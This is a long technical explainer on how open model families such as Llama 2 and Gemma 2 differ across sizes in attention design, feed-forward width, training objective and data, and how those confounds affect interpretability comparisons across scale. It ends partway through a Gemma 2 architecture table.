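# How commercial open model families differ from size to size, and what that does to interpretability comparisons across scale

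## What a size ladder is, and what a fair comparison across sizes requires

A size ladder is a set of language models of increasing size that researchers compare to see what changes with scale. Size is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), usually given in millions (M) or billions (B). Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen each come in several sizes under one name, and anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) and study them. This makes these commercial open families convenient for interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside a model to work out how it arrives at its output.

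In a cross-scale comparison, researchers measure the same internal property in models of several sizes and look for a trend. The trend is evidence about scale only if the models on the ladder differ in little besides size. Commercial families differ in much else, since a small model may have been distilled from a larger one, trained on less text, or built with a different kind of attention.

### Why researchers compare sizes

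People most want to understand large models, but researchers work out most of their methods on small ones, which are cheap to run and simple enough to analyze by hand. The most detailed analyses concern models with only a few layers, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), and the same experiments on the largest open models would cost more than most academic laboratories can afford. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds that the possible combinations of components multiply as models get deeper and wider, until there are too many to inspect one at a time.

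Researchers hope that findings carry over from one size to another, and there is some evidence that they do. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used a mechanism that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2 Small to predict how the larger GPT-2 Medium handles a different task, and to find a way to correct its errors. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found much the same algorithms at very different sizes of Pythia, the standard controlled suite (a size ladder trained under one recipe so that, as far as possible, only size differs). Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred interpretability tools between 110 pairs of models from 1B to 72B, though how much carried over depended on the text they used to match each pair.

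*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principle for saying which other models a finding covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak universality, where different models arrive at the same algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge as well, and finds better support for the weak form. Comparing models across a size ladder is one way to check whether a finding carries over, provided the ladder is fair.

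### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. The embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them instead of replacing them. The running total is the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

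$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus whatever the components up to that point have added to it, so a researcher can ask what one component contributed.

The attention term consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes query, key and value vectors for every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted mix of values into the stream. This moves information from one position to another. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own key and value head, while in grouped-query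 attention (GQA), several query heads share one key-value head.

The MLP term is the feed-forward layer. It processes each position separately, expanding the vector, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking the result back to the original size. Researchers associate it with transforming features and recalling facts.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into scores, one per token in the vocabulary. Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score output tokens, which is called tied embeddings. These vocabulary matrices complicate the idea of size because they make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Pythia-70M has fewer than 19 million parameters outside these matrices. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend counting only the parameters outside the embeddings for most analyses.

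### Probes, ablations and circuits

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text) to test what they encode. One might train it to distinguish true statements about where someone served in the army from false ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did this for many such facts on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. They defined error as the chance that the probe ranks a false statement above a true one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labelled examples and a probe that used all layers, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B.

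An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. In comparisons across sizes, a wider model also gives the probe more numbers to work with, so part of any improvement may come from the probe rather than the model. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it predicts them.

An ablation switches off a component to see what the model loses. If a text has mentioned Harry Potter and now reaches "Harry" again, does the model still predict "Potter" once an induction head is off? In practice the researcher replaces the head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on some other text. A small loss is hard to interpret, because another component may do the same job. If large models have more such spares, a given head will look less important in them even though the mechanism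 is unchanged. (In training reports "ablation" has a second meaning, a training run that changes one design choice.)

The third measurement is circuit size. A circuit is the set of attention heads and other components that carries out a particular task, such as continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance when they gave everything outside the set activations from a sentence with the names changed. Circuits grew with model size from 70M to 2.8B parameters, even though the algorithm stayed roughly the same. The measured size depends on the 80% threshold and on how many heads the model has, so sizes are harder to compare if a family changes its attention design partway up the ladder.

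### What a confound is

A confound is something that changes along with size and could itself produce a trend credited to size. Suppose a company releases three models. It trained the large one from scratch on ordinary next-token prediction, and trained the small and medium ones to imitate a bigger model. If a probe for false statements does poorly on the small and medium models and much better on the large one, the cause could be scale, the training method, or both. Testing the same three models more carefully won't settle which, because the ladder contains no large model trained by imitation and no smaller one trained from scratch.

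Confounds can also hide or distort a trend. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) used a method based on model internals to shorten the token sequences that four Qwen3.5 models need for low-resource languages. The savings grew from 0.8B to 9B, except at 4B. The authors hypothesize that the 4B model's tendency to generate "thinking" tokens interfered, which would make the exception a result of training rather than size. A ladder that stopped at 4B might have suggested that the savings stop growing.

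Studies differ in whether they assume that models in one family differ only in size. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, treats Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B as a controlled family in which it can isolate scale. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares the smallest and largest members of six families but explicitly declines to claim that only parameter count differs, since the released files do not reveal the data and computation used for each size. This caution is the better default. One-family ladders still have some value, because their models can share features that models from different companies generally do not. The three Qwen3.5 models in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), for example, at least share a chat template and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

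The researcher's procedure also has to stay the same across sizes. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested how far models' answers depend on their written reasoning steps, and had to compress the largest models to fit them on one graphics card. When Xin compressed Qwen3-4B as a check, its measured reliance dropped from 0.913 to 0.869. Reliance rose with size in the study, so compression probably made the trend look weaker than it is. If the study had instead reported a decline, compressing only the largest models could have created or exaggerated it.

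Models can also differ by chance. Trott compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in every run, but often in different layers. Commercial families normally offer one model per size, so a difference between sizes in where a mechanism sits may be due to chance.

### Five kinds of difference

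**Architecture** is the design of the network, including its depth and width, the number of heads, the type of attention (MHA or GQA), and whether the embeddings are tied. A bigger model has to be deeper or wider somewhere. The confounds are the choices that a company could have kept the same at every size but didn't, and they may matter a lot. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which examined three types of circuit in six models, the type of attention predicted the shape of a circuit better than parameter count did. Six models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to read every structural change as an effect of scale.

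The **training objective** is what the model learns to match. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token of real text. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another model (the teacher).

**Data** covers both which text a model was trained on and how much. A model's token budget is the number of tokens it was trained on. According to Xin, the budget rises with size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, whereas every Qwen3 model in the study had 36 trillion tokens. A trend across sizes in Gemma 3 or Llama 3 could therefore come from model size, the amount of training text, or both.

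**Lineage** is the set of earlier models from which a model took its weights or training signal. Distillation changes lineage as well as objective. Pruning ties a small model even more closely to its parent, because it makes the small model by removing layers, heads or neurons from the larger trained one. If the two share a circuit, the small model may have inherited it, so the match is much weaker evidence for universality than a match between two separately trained models.

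**Post-training** is the instruction tuning or reinforcement learning applied to a base model, which has only been pretrained. Its effect can vary sharply with size. In Xin's task, models tracked letters as they swapped places between boxes. Post-training raised the share of runs with correct steps from 53% to 93% in Qwen3-1.7B but made almost no difference at 4B, where the base model already reached 97%. A better training method can also make a smaller model outperform a larger one. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a 0.6B Qwen3 model trained with an improved form of reinforcement learning solved 41.8% of a set of hard mathematics problems, while a 1.7B model trained with the standard form solved 30.1%.

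*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used data on 92 open base models to predict their benchmark scores. Adding details of architecture and data to parameter and token counts improved the predictions by 3 to 28%. These are correlations, and they concern scores rather than mechanisms, but choices that affect scores probably affect the models' internals too. The benefit of added parameters also depended on the model family in Wu and Wei's probes, where each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Within a family, the curve of error against size predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is useful for planning a probe, but it doesn't show that parameter count causes the change in error.

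### Why companies vary the recipe, and where they record it

Model families are uneven mostly for practical reasons. While a model generates text, the server keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and the memory needed grows with the size of the model and the number of users. Shared key-value heads reduce that memory, so they are most attractive in the models that are most expensive to serve. A model meant for a phone has to fit in the phone's memory, so its designers may tie its embeddings or limit the length of text it handles. A company that already has a strong large model can prune it or use it as a teacher, and may get a good small model for less than the cost of training one from scratch.

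Customers want the best model they can run at a given size, and nobody promised them models designed for scientific comparison, so none of this is a product fault. It leads to error only when a researcher treats the product line as an experiment. Trott makes the more general point that the available models mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models.

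Companies publish most of the relevant facts. A family's technical report usually has tables listing each size's architecture and often its token budget, and the text may mention a teacher. The model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the download, tends to give the context length (how much text the model can handle at once), the type of post-training and sometimes the parent model. A configuration file that comes with the weights lists the number of layers, query heads and key-value heads, and typically whether the embeddings are tied. The model files are also worth checking for parameter counts. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* took its counts from them rather than from the model names, and got 0.75B, 1.9B and 4.7B for its three Qwen3.5 models.

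These differences are mostly disclosed but easy to overlook. One that invalidates a comparison may appear in a single column of a table. Training data is the main exception. Liu and colleagues could find a partial breakdown of the data for many models, but relatively few developers release the full corpus. Without it, outsiders can't check whether two sizes were trained on the same text.

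## Llama 2: shared keys and values only in the largest released model

The Llama 2 family comes close to allowing a fair comparison across model sizes. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that Meta trained every size on 2 trillion tokens from the same mix of public text, with the same tokenizer, batch size and 4,096-token context. However, the paper's summary table shows that the attention mechanism differs by size. The 7B and 13B models use multi-head attention (MHA), while the 34B and 70B models use grouped-query attention (GQA).

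Meta withheld the 34B model when it released the others because it had not had time to test the model's safety sufficiently. Outside researchers therefore got 7B, 13B and 70B models, of which only the 70B uses GQA. The 34B model also uses GQA, so its release would have let them compare two sizes with GQA and two without. As it is, any difference between the 70B model and the smaller two could come from its size or its attention.

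### Attention with and without sharing

Let $X$ be the residual stream entering a layer, with one row per token and $d$ numbers in each row. Leaving out the position encoding and the mask that hides later tokens, head $i$ in MHA computes

$$O_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_i, \qquad Q_i = XW_Q^i,\quad K_i = XW_K^i,\quad V_i = XW_V^i,$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions per head and the softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights. Each head then passes its mix of values through its own output matrix, and the layer adds $\sum_i O_iW_O^i$ to the stream.

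Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced the variant that Meta adopted. The $h$ query heads form groups of $r$, and each group has one key head and one value head:

$$O_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_{g(i)}, \qquad g(i) = \lfloor i/r \rfloor, \qquad r = h/n_{\mathrm{kv}}.$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ is the number of key-value heads, and heads are numbered from zero. If $n_{\mathrm{kv}} = h$, the formula gives ordinary MHA. If $n_{\mathrm{kv}} = 1$, all query heads share one key-value head, which is called multi-query attention (MQA).

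Query heads in a group have separate query and output matrices, so they can attend to different tokens and write to the residual stream in different directions. But they share the same keys, and they all read the same value vector from a given token.

Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so $r = 8$, and each head has 128 dimensions. The number of key and value parameters per layer under each design would be

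$$\text{MHA: } 2 \times 8192 \times (64 \times 128) \approx 134.2\text{M}, \qquad \text{GQA: } 2 \times 8192 \times (8 \times 128) \approx 16.8\text{M}.$$

Sharing keys and values removes about 9.4 billion parameters across the 80 layers, but Meta's main reason for it was to reduce memory use during text generation. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for one full 4,096-token context would take about 10.7 GB under MHA. Under GQA they take 1.3 GB, less than the 2.1 GB they take in the 7B model.

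### A second change, in the feed-forward layers

The configuration files show another difference. *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes the file for the 7B model. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the 13B file, *Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json*, and the 70B settings are in its *Platypus2-70B / config.json*, which belongs to a model derived from Llama 2 70B. The learning rates below come from Touvron and colleagues.

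| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 80 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 5,120 | 8,192 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| Feed-forward width | 11,008 | 13,824 | 28,672 |
| Feed-forward width ÷ stream width | 2.69 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |

At the 7B model's ratio, the 70B model would have a feed-forward width of 22,016, but its actual width is 1.3 times that. Meta used the same factor in its attention experiments to make up for the parameters that sharing removes, so it very probably widened the released model for the same reason. The reference code that Mintlify reproduces has separate settings for the number of key-value heads and the feed-forward multiplier, so either change can be made without the other.

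Each feed-forward layer has three weight matrices, so widening them adds about 164 million parameters per layer, more than the 117 million that sharing keys and values removes. The model has about 69.0 billion parameters. With multi-head attention and the narrower feed-forward layers, it would have had 65.3 billion, the size of the largest Llama 1 model. Meta may have kept that model's shape and made only these two changes.

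As a result, feed-forward layers hold about 82% of the parameters in each layer of the 70B model, compared with 67% in the smaller two. Researchers associate these layers with recalling facts, so the extra width may matter more than the shared keys and values in a study of factual knowledge. Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models, and here it halves between 13B and 70B, which adds another difference to the comparison.

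### Meta's own comparison of attention designs

Before settling on GQA, Touvron and colleagues trained 30B models with MHA, MQA and GQA on 150 billion tokens each. The GQA model had eight key-value heads. To keep the models similar in total size, they widened the feed-forward layers by a factor of 1.3 in the GQA model and 1.33 in the MQA model.

The GQA model did about as well as the MHA model on most tests. It scored 75.4 against 75.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and 42.5 against 43.0 on a set of hard science questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 26.9 against 28.0, but both scores are close to the 25 expected from guessing, so that comparison is not very informative. The MQA model was slightly worse on average.

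The practical gains were much clearer. The MHA model ran out of memory at a batch of 1,024 texts with contexts of 256 tokens, and at a batch of 128 with contexts of about 2,000 tokens. The other two models completed both runs. Eight key-value heads also suited Meta's servers, which spread a large model over eight graphics cards. A single shared head can't be split, so every card would need a copy.

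This experiment was good evidence for a product decision, but it can't determine whether GQA changes a model's internals. The researchers measured benchmark scores, and two models can reach the same score with different circuits. The training runs used only 7.5% as many tokens as those of the released models. The feed-forward width also changed, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the attention type.

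### What sharing changes for a researcher

Shared keys and values affect ablation most directly. In the 7B and 13B models, each key-value head serves one query head, so switching off either has much the same effect. At 70B, zeroing one query head's output removes 1 of the 64 heads in a layer, but zeroing one value head disables eight query heads. If a study zeroes values at every size, each ablation removes 1/32 of a layer's attention at 7B, 1/40 at 13B and 1/8 at 70B. The largest model would then seem to depend on fewer heads even if its mechanisms were the same.

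Head counts have the same problem. The 7B model has 1,024 heads and the 13B model has 1,600. The 70B model has 5,120 query heads but only 640 key-value heads, so it has five times as many heads as the 7B model if query heads are counted, and fewer if key-value heads are. A statement such as "the circuit uses 2% of the heads" means little in a comparison between these models unless the researcher says which kind of head it refers to.

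Sharing also limits how much of the residual stream attention can read. In the smaller models, the value matrices of one layer can together read every dimension, but at 70B they can read at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 of 8,192. Heads in a group also have the same key and value matrices, so a researcher who compares heads by those matrices may find more duplication at 70B simply because of the sharing. Sharing also affects patching (copying an activation from one run of the model into another), since a patched value reaches all eight query heads in the group.

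Sharing keys and values is less of a problem for probes on the residual stream. They read the sum of everything the layers have written, which is the same kind of object at every size and doesn't depend on how heads are counted. The sharing could still affect what ends up in the stream, as could the wider feed-forward layers.

### Three studies that used the Llama 2 ladder

The following studies, all from 2023, soon after the models' release, each compared 7B, 13B and 70B on some aspect of factual knowledge.

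*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) studies how to predict when a model will get a fact wrong. It treats a question as a set of constraints. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the player's name is the constraint, and the researchers measured how strongly the model attends to it just before answering. Across ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts, more attention to the constraint went with more correct answers. A simple classifier trained on the attention weights alone predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did.

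The paper's appendix notes that the 70B model uses grouped-query attention (GQA) and says this doesn't alter the analysis, which concerns attention weights and what heads write to the residual stream. That is correct by definition, because every query head still has its own attention weights. But sharing keys may change the typical size or pattern of those weights. This hardly matters for the main finding, since the link between attention and correctness appears within each model separately.

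Their claims about scale are more vulnerable. The researchers report that larger models attend more to the constraints and succeed more often, but any comparison between the 70B model and a smaller one also involves a change in attention mechanism. Another result depends entirely on the 70B model. At 7B and 13B, the classifier could use only the first half of the layers and lose almost no accuracy, so a user could stop a failing answer early. At 70B, stopping early reduced accuracy somewhat. Larger models might need their later layers more, but the study can't separate that explanation from three other differences: the 70B model shared keys and values, had twice as many layers as the 13B one, and was run at 8-bit precision to fit on one graphics card.

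Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models hold something like a map and a timeline. They ran headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through each model, and trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict coordinates or dates. The table gives the share of variation that the probes explained on new examples ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect), at 60% of each model's depth.

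| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, books and films | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The central conclusion, that models represent space and time linearly, doesn't depend on the 70B model, because the world probe already explains 88% of the variation at 7B. The claim that accuracy grows with size doesn't depend on it either, because accuracy also grew across six sizes of Pythia, from 160M to 6.9B. Pythia did much worse than Llama overall, which the researchers attribute to its smaller training set of 300 billion tokens.

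The gains from 13B to 70B are larger than those from 7B to 13B, but the increase in size is also larger, at almost two and a half doublings compared with a little less than one. Per doubling, four of the six datasets improve more slowly on the second step than on the first. Only New York City and the artworks improve faster, with New York gaining about 0.02 per doubling on the first step and 0.05 on the second. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. That suggestion relies on the 70B result, and the evidence for it is thin. When they left a whole borough out of the probe's training data, the 70B model's error on that borough was 0.433, where chance is 0.5.

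I would not look to GQA first to explain the New York jump.

The wider feed-forward layers are a more likely explanation, since they might help store facts about obscure local places. The probe also had twice as many input values at 70B as at 7B.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and concluded that models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". Much of this already holds at 13B, where true and false statements separate clearly, as they do at 70B, when plotted along the directions in which the activations vary most. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers also scored above 95% on Spanish-English translations at both sizes.

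The argument that larger models represent truth more abstractly depends more on the 70B model. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the 7B model groups statements by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". At 13B, true statements separate from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. Both kinds separate in the same direction only at 70B. The 13B model provides some support on its own, because a similar shift occurs as city statements and their negations pass through its layers. But the evidence for the change from 13B to 70B comes from one model with a different design.

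GQA is more likely to have affected a patching result in the appendix than any other result in the study. The 7B and 13B models gather information about a whole statement at its final punctuation mark. The 70B model does this for statements about cities but not for translations. Attention moves information from one token to another, so a change in where information collects could well come from a change in attention.

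This also complicates the study's interventions, in which Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a probe's direction to make a model treat false statements as true. They tested this on translations, so the shifts at 13B and 70B may not have acted on the same kind of summary. Whether the effect grew with size depended on the probe. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is complete success, the directions that logistic regression found in city statements scored 0.13 at 13B and 0.55 at 70B. Directions from a simpler method, the difference between the average true and average false activation, fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

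Later work gives another reason not to treat scale as a requirement. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) produced a linear separation of true and false statements in a one-layer toy transformer. The separation appeared when true statements tended to occur alongside other true ones, and only after the network had memorized individual facts.

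Llama 1 would allow a partial check on all three studies, because its four sizes, from 7B to 65B, all use MHA. If the two kinds of number comparison also line up at 65B, GQA isn't needed to explain why they line up at 70B. The check would be imperfect because Meta trained the two smaller Llama 1 models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

### Does GQA make circuits smaller?

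Sohan Venkatesh's *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026) directly examines the effect of attention design by comparing three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The three tasks were completing a sentence with the right person's name (as in the example of John and Mary), induction on random repeated tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France.

For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and switched them off in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The fewer heads this took, the more concentrated the circuit is. Venkatesh used two sets of facts, one that each model answered correctly and one that all three models in its family answered correctly.

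| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Names | Induction | Facts: each model's own | Facts: shared in family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Every Qwen count is lower than every Pythia count on the same task, and Qwen's counts barely change with model size. Venkatesh concludes that GQA concentrates circuits and that large GQA models may therefore be easier to study than researchers had assumed.

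The counts, however, probably use different units. Venkatesh describes the ablation as zeroing values, which in a GQA model removes the output of every query head in the group. The list of the most important heads for the names task also suggests this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top five are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, which all share the second key-value head. The top five in each of the other two Qwen models also share a single key-value head, so each model's top five looks like one ablation recorded five times.

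If so, each Qwen ablation removed six or seven query heads. Counted in query heads, the induction results would be up to 14, 36 and 42 for Qwen, compared with 22 and 28 for the two Pythia models that could do the task. The names task would take six or seven query heads in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. On these two tasks the advantage of GQA disappears or even reverses. (These are upper limits for induction, since some of the later ablations may have hit a group that was already silent.)

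The factual recall result holds up better, because six or seven query heads is still far fewer than 50 or 93. The Pythia-160M result is even stranger, since 135 is nearly all of that model's 144 heads. But Pythia-6.9B needed only four ablations on the facts it answered correctly itself, so an MHA model can also have a concentrated circuit. The prompts also differed. Pythia completed plain sentences, while Qwen received prompts in a question-and-answer format.

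It is also unclear whether the Qwen ablations found circuits specific to these tasks. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the critical heads for both names and facts are in the first layer. At 1.5B, zeroing one key-value head there removes half of the layer's attention before any later layer has processed the text, which could damage almost anything the model does. Venkatesh checked that switching off heads in other layers did no harm, but a better control would be to zero the other key-value head in the first layer, or to measure the damage on unrelated text.

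Venkatesh also reports that Qwen circuits stay the same whichever set of facts is used, while Pythia circuits shift. The shared facts make up 70% to 86% of each Qwen model's own facts but only 24% of Pythia-6.9B's, so the two sets differ more for Pythia-6.9B. This larger difference may account for some of Pythia's apparent instability.

The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B are also inconsistent. The text reports that this model needs eight ablations on factual recall while the two larger models need one, and calls the difference a phase transition, but the results table lists one ablation for all three. A separate test does support a difference in location, since switching off all attention in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% at 0.5B and by more than 90% at the larger sizes. No separate test supports the claim that the circuit collapses from eight heads to one.

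The broadest objection, which Venkatesh concedes, is that attention type coincides with training data, tokenizer and training recipe, because all the MHA models are Pythia and all the GQA models are Qwen2.5. Venkatesh considers GQA the simplest explanation but says that isolating its effect would take matched models trained with and without it. *Architecture, Not Scale* is therefore good evidence that attention design can change what an ablation study measures, but weak evidence that GQA changes the underlying mechanism.

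### What a matched test would look like

One way to get matched models is to convert an existing one. Ainslie and colleagues did this with T5, a Google model that reads its input with one stack of layers (the encoder) and writes its output with another (the decoder). For each group of heads, they averaged the key matrices into one and did the same with the value matrices:

$$W_K^{(g)} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in g} W_K^i, \qquad W_V^{(g)} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in g} W_V^i.$$

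The converted model was then trained for another 5% of the original number of steps to adapt. Averaging the heads in each group worked better than keeping one of them or starting with random matrices. The largest T5 model scored 47.1 on average after conversion to eight groups, compared with 47.2 before, and the time per example fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. Like Meta's experiments, these tests measured quality and speed and did not examine the circuits.

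An interpretability version could start from Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is public. Its 16 heads per layer would become two groups of eight, the same ratio as in Llama 2 70B. Five percent of Pythia's token budget is about 15 billion tokens, which is probably within reach of a university group. A second copy would keep MHA and get the same additional training, so the extra tokens could not explain a difference. Both copies would keep the original feed-forward layers.

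The researcher would then run the same tasks on both models, ablating first one query head at a time and then eight at a time. Each group of eight in the MHA copy would match a group that shares keys and values in the converted copy. If GQA concentrates circuits, the converted model should need fewer ablations both for single heads and for groups of eight. If the difference appears only when the researcher zeroes shared values in one model and single heads in the other, it comes from counting ablations in different units.

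A converted model inherits its circuits from its MHA parent, so a null result might only mean that 15 billion tokens were too few to reorganize them. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a GQA model from scratch for comparison. A stronger test would train both designs from random weights on the same data, with several seeds for each, and would vary the feed-forward width separately. The research suite OlmPool does part of this by varying the number of key-value heads, and Google did part of it by comparing MHA with GQA while developing Gemma 2.

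## Gemma 2: two sizes taught by a larger model and one trained from scratch

Gemma 2 avoids the main problem with Llama 2. All three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, use GQA with two query heads per key-value head. They also share a tokenizer, an 8,192-token context and tied embeddings. However, the training objective changes between the 9B and 27B models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024) reports in *Gemma 2* that it distilled the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, but trained the 27B model from scratch on 13 trillion.

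Again, the largest model differs from the two smaller ones in more than size. If a mechanism looks different at 27B, the cause could be the model's size, the way Google trained it, or one of several design choices that also change between 9B and 27B.

### What the distilled models learned to match

Let $x_c$ be the text so far and $x^*$ the token that actually comes next. Next-token training raises the probability of $x^*$ alone, while distillation fits the student's probability for every token to the teacher's. If $P_S$ stands for the student's probabilities and $P_T$ for the teacher's, the losses at one position are

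$$L_{\text{next token}} = -\log P_S(x^* \mid x_c), \qquad L_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_x P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c).$$

The second formula does not include the token that actually came next. That token affects the student only as part of the context for later positions.

Suppose the text so far is "After lunch she made a cup of", the next word is "coffee", and only three continuations are possible. The probabilities here are invented.

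| Token | Student now | Real text | Teacher | Push from next-token training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| water | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |

Each push is the target minus the student's current probability. It gives the direction and relative strength with which one training step moves that token's score. The two losses are almost equal, at 1.20 and 1.18, but they move the score of "tea" in opposite directions. Next-token training lowers it because this sentence happened to continue with "coffee", while distillation raises it because the teacher gives "tea" a higher probability than any other drink.

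Over many similar sentences, next-token training would also learn a sensible probability for "tea", since some of those sentences continue that way. Distillation provides that information at every position, so the student needs fewer examples. But the student also learns the teacher's errors. If the teacher consistently gives "water" too much probability, distilling on more text will not correct the student's estimate.

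The Gemma Team turned to distillation because training small models on more text was bringing diminishing gains. According to the first version of *Gemma 2*, from June 2024, Google ran the teacher once over the text and stored only a sampled subset of its probabilities to train the students, because the vocabulary has 256,000 entries. Storing every probability for the 2B model's 2 trillion tokens would have taken about an exabyte (a million terabytes) at two bytes each.

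### Which model was the teacher?

The Gemma Team never plainly names the teacher, describing it only as a large model. The best clue is an experiment in which the team distilled a 7B model into a 2B one, explaining that this kept the size ratio close to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". This makes a 27B teacher likely for the 9B model but does not cover the released 2B model.

Google's other publications do not settle the question. Ji (2024), in *Gemma explained* on Google's developer blog, wrote that the 27B model taught both smaller ones. Because Google published the post, it is some evidence, but Ji was summarizing the technical report and may have been interpreting the same sentence. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, which announced the 2B model, mentions only "larger models".

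The teacher's identity matters most when a study finds that the sizes agree. A mechanism common to all three models is weaker evidence for universality if the released 27B model taught the other two, because the 27B model is then less independent of them than if the teacher was some other model. The teacher's identity hardly matters for differences between the sizes, because the 27B model was trained on a different objective from the other two either way.

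The Gemma Team describes one post-training procedure for all the instruction-tuned models, with no stated exception for the 27B. A larger teacher wrote most of the example responses, and the team also distilled that teacher into the student on text the student had generated. Only the 27B base model can therefore safely be called "trained from scratch", and a study of the chat models may be comparing three models that all had a teacher at some stage.

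### What else changes at 27B

The table combines the Gemma Team's figures with ratios calculated from them. The feed-forward widths and the attention scaling come from configuration files.

| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | match a teacher | match a teacher | predict the next token |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Total parameters | 2.61B | 9.24B | 27.23B |
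| Tokens per parameter | 765 | 866 | 477 |
| Tokens per parameter outside the embeddings | 988 | 961 | 499 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |
| Query heads per layer | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Key-value heads per layer | 4 | 8 | 16 |
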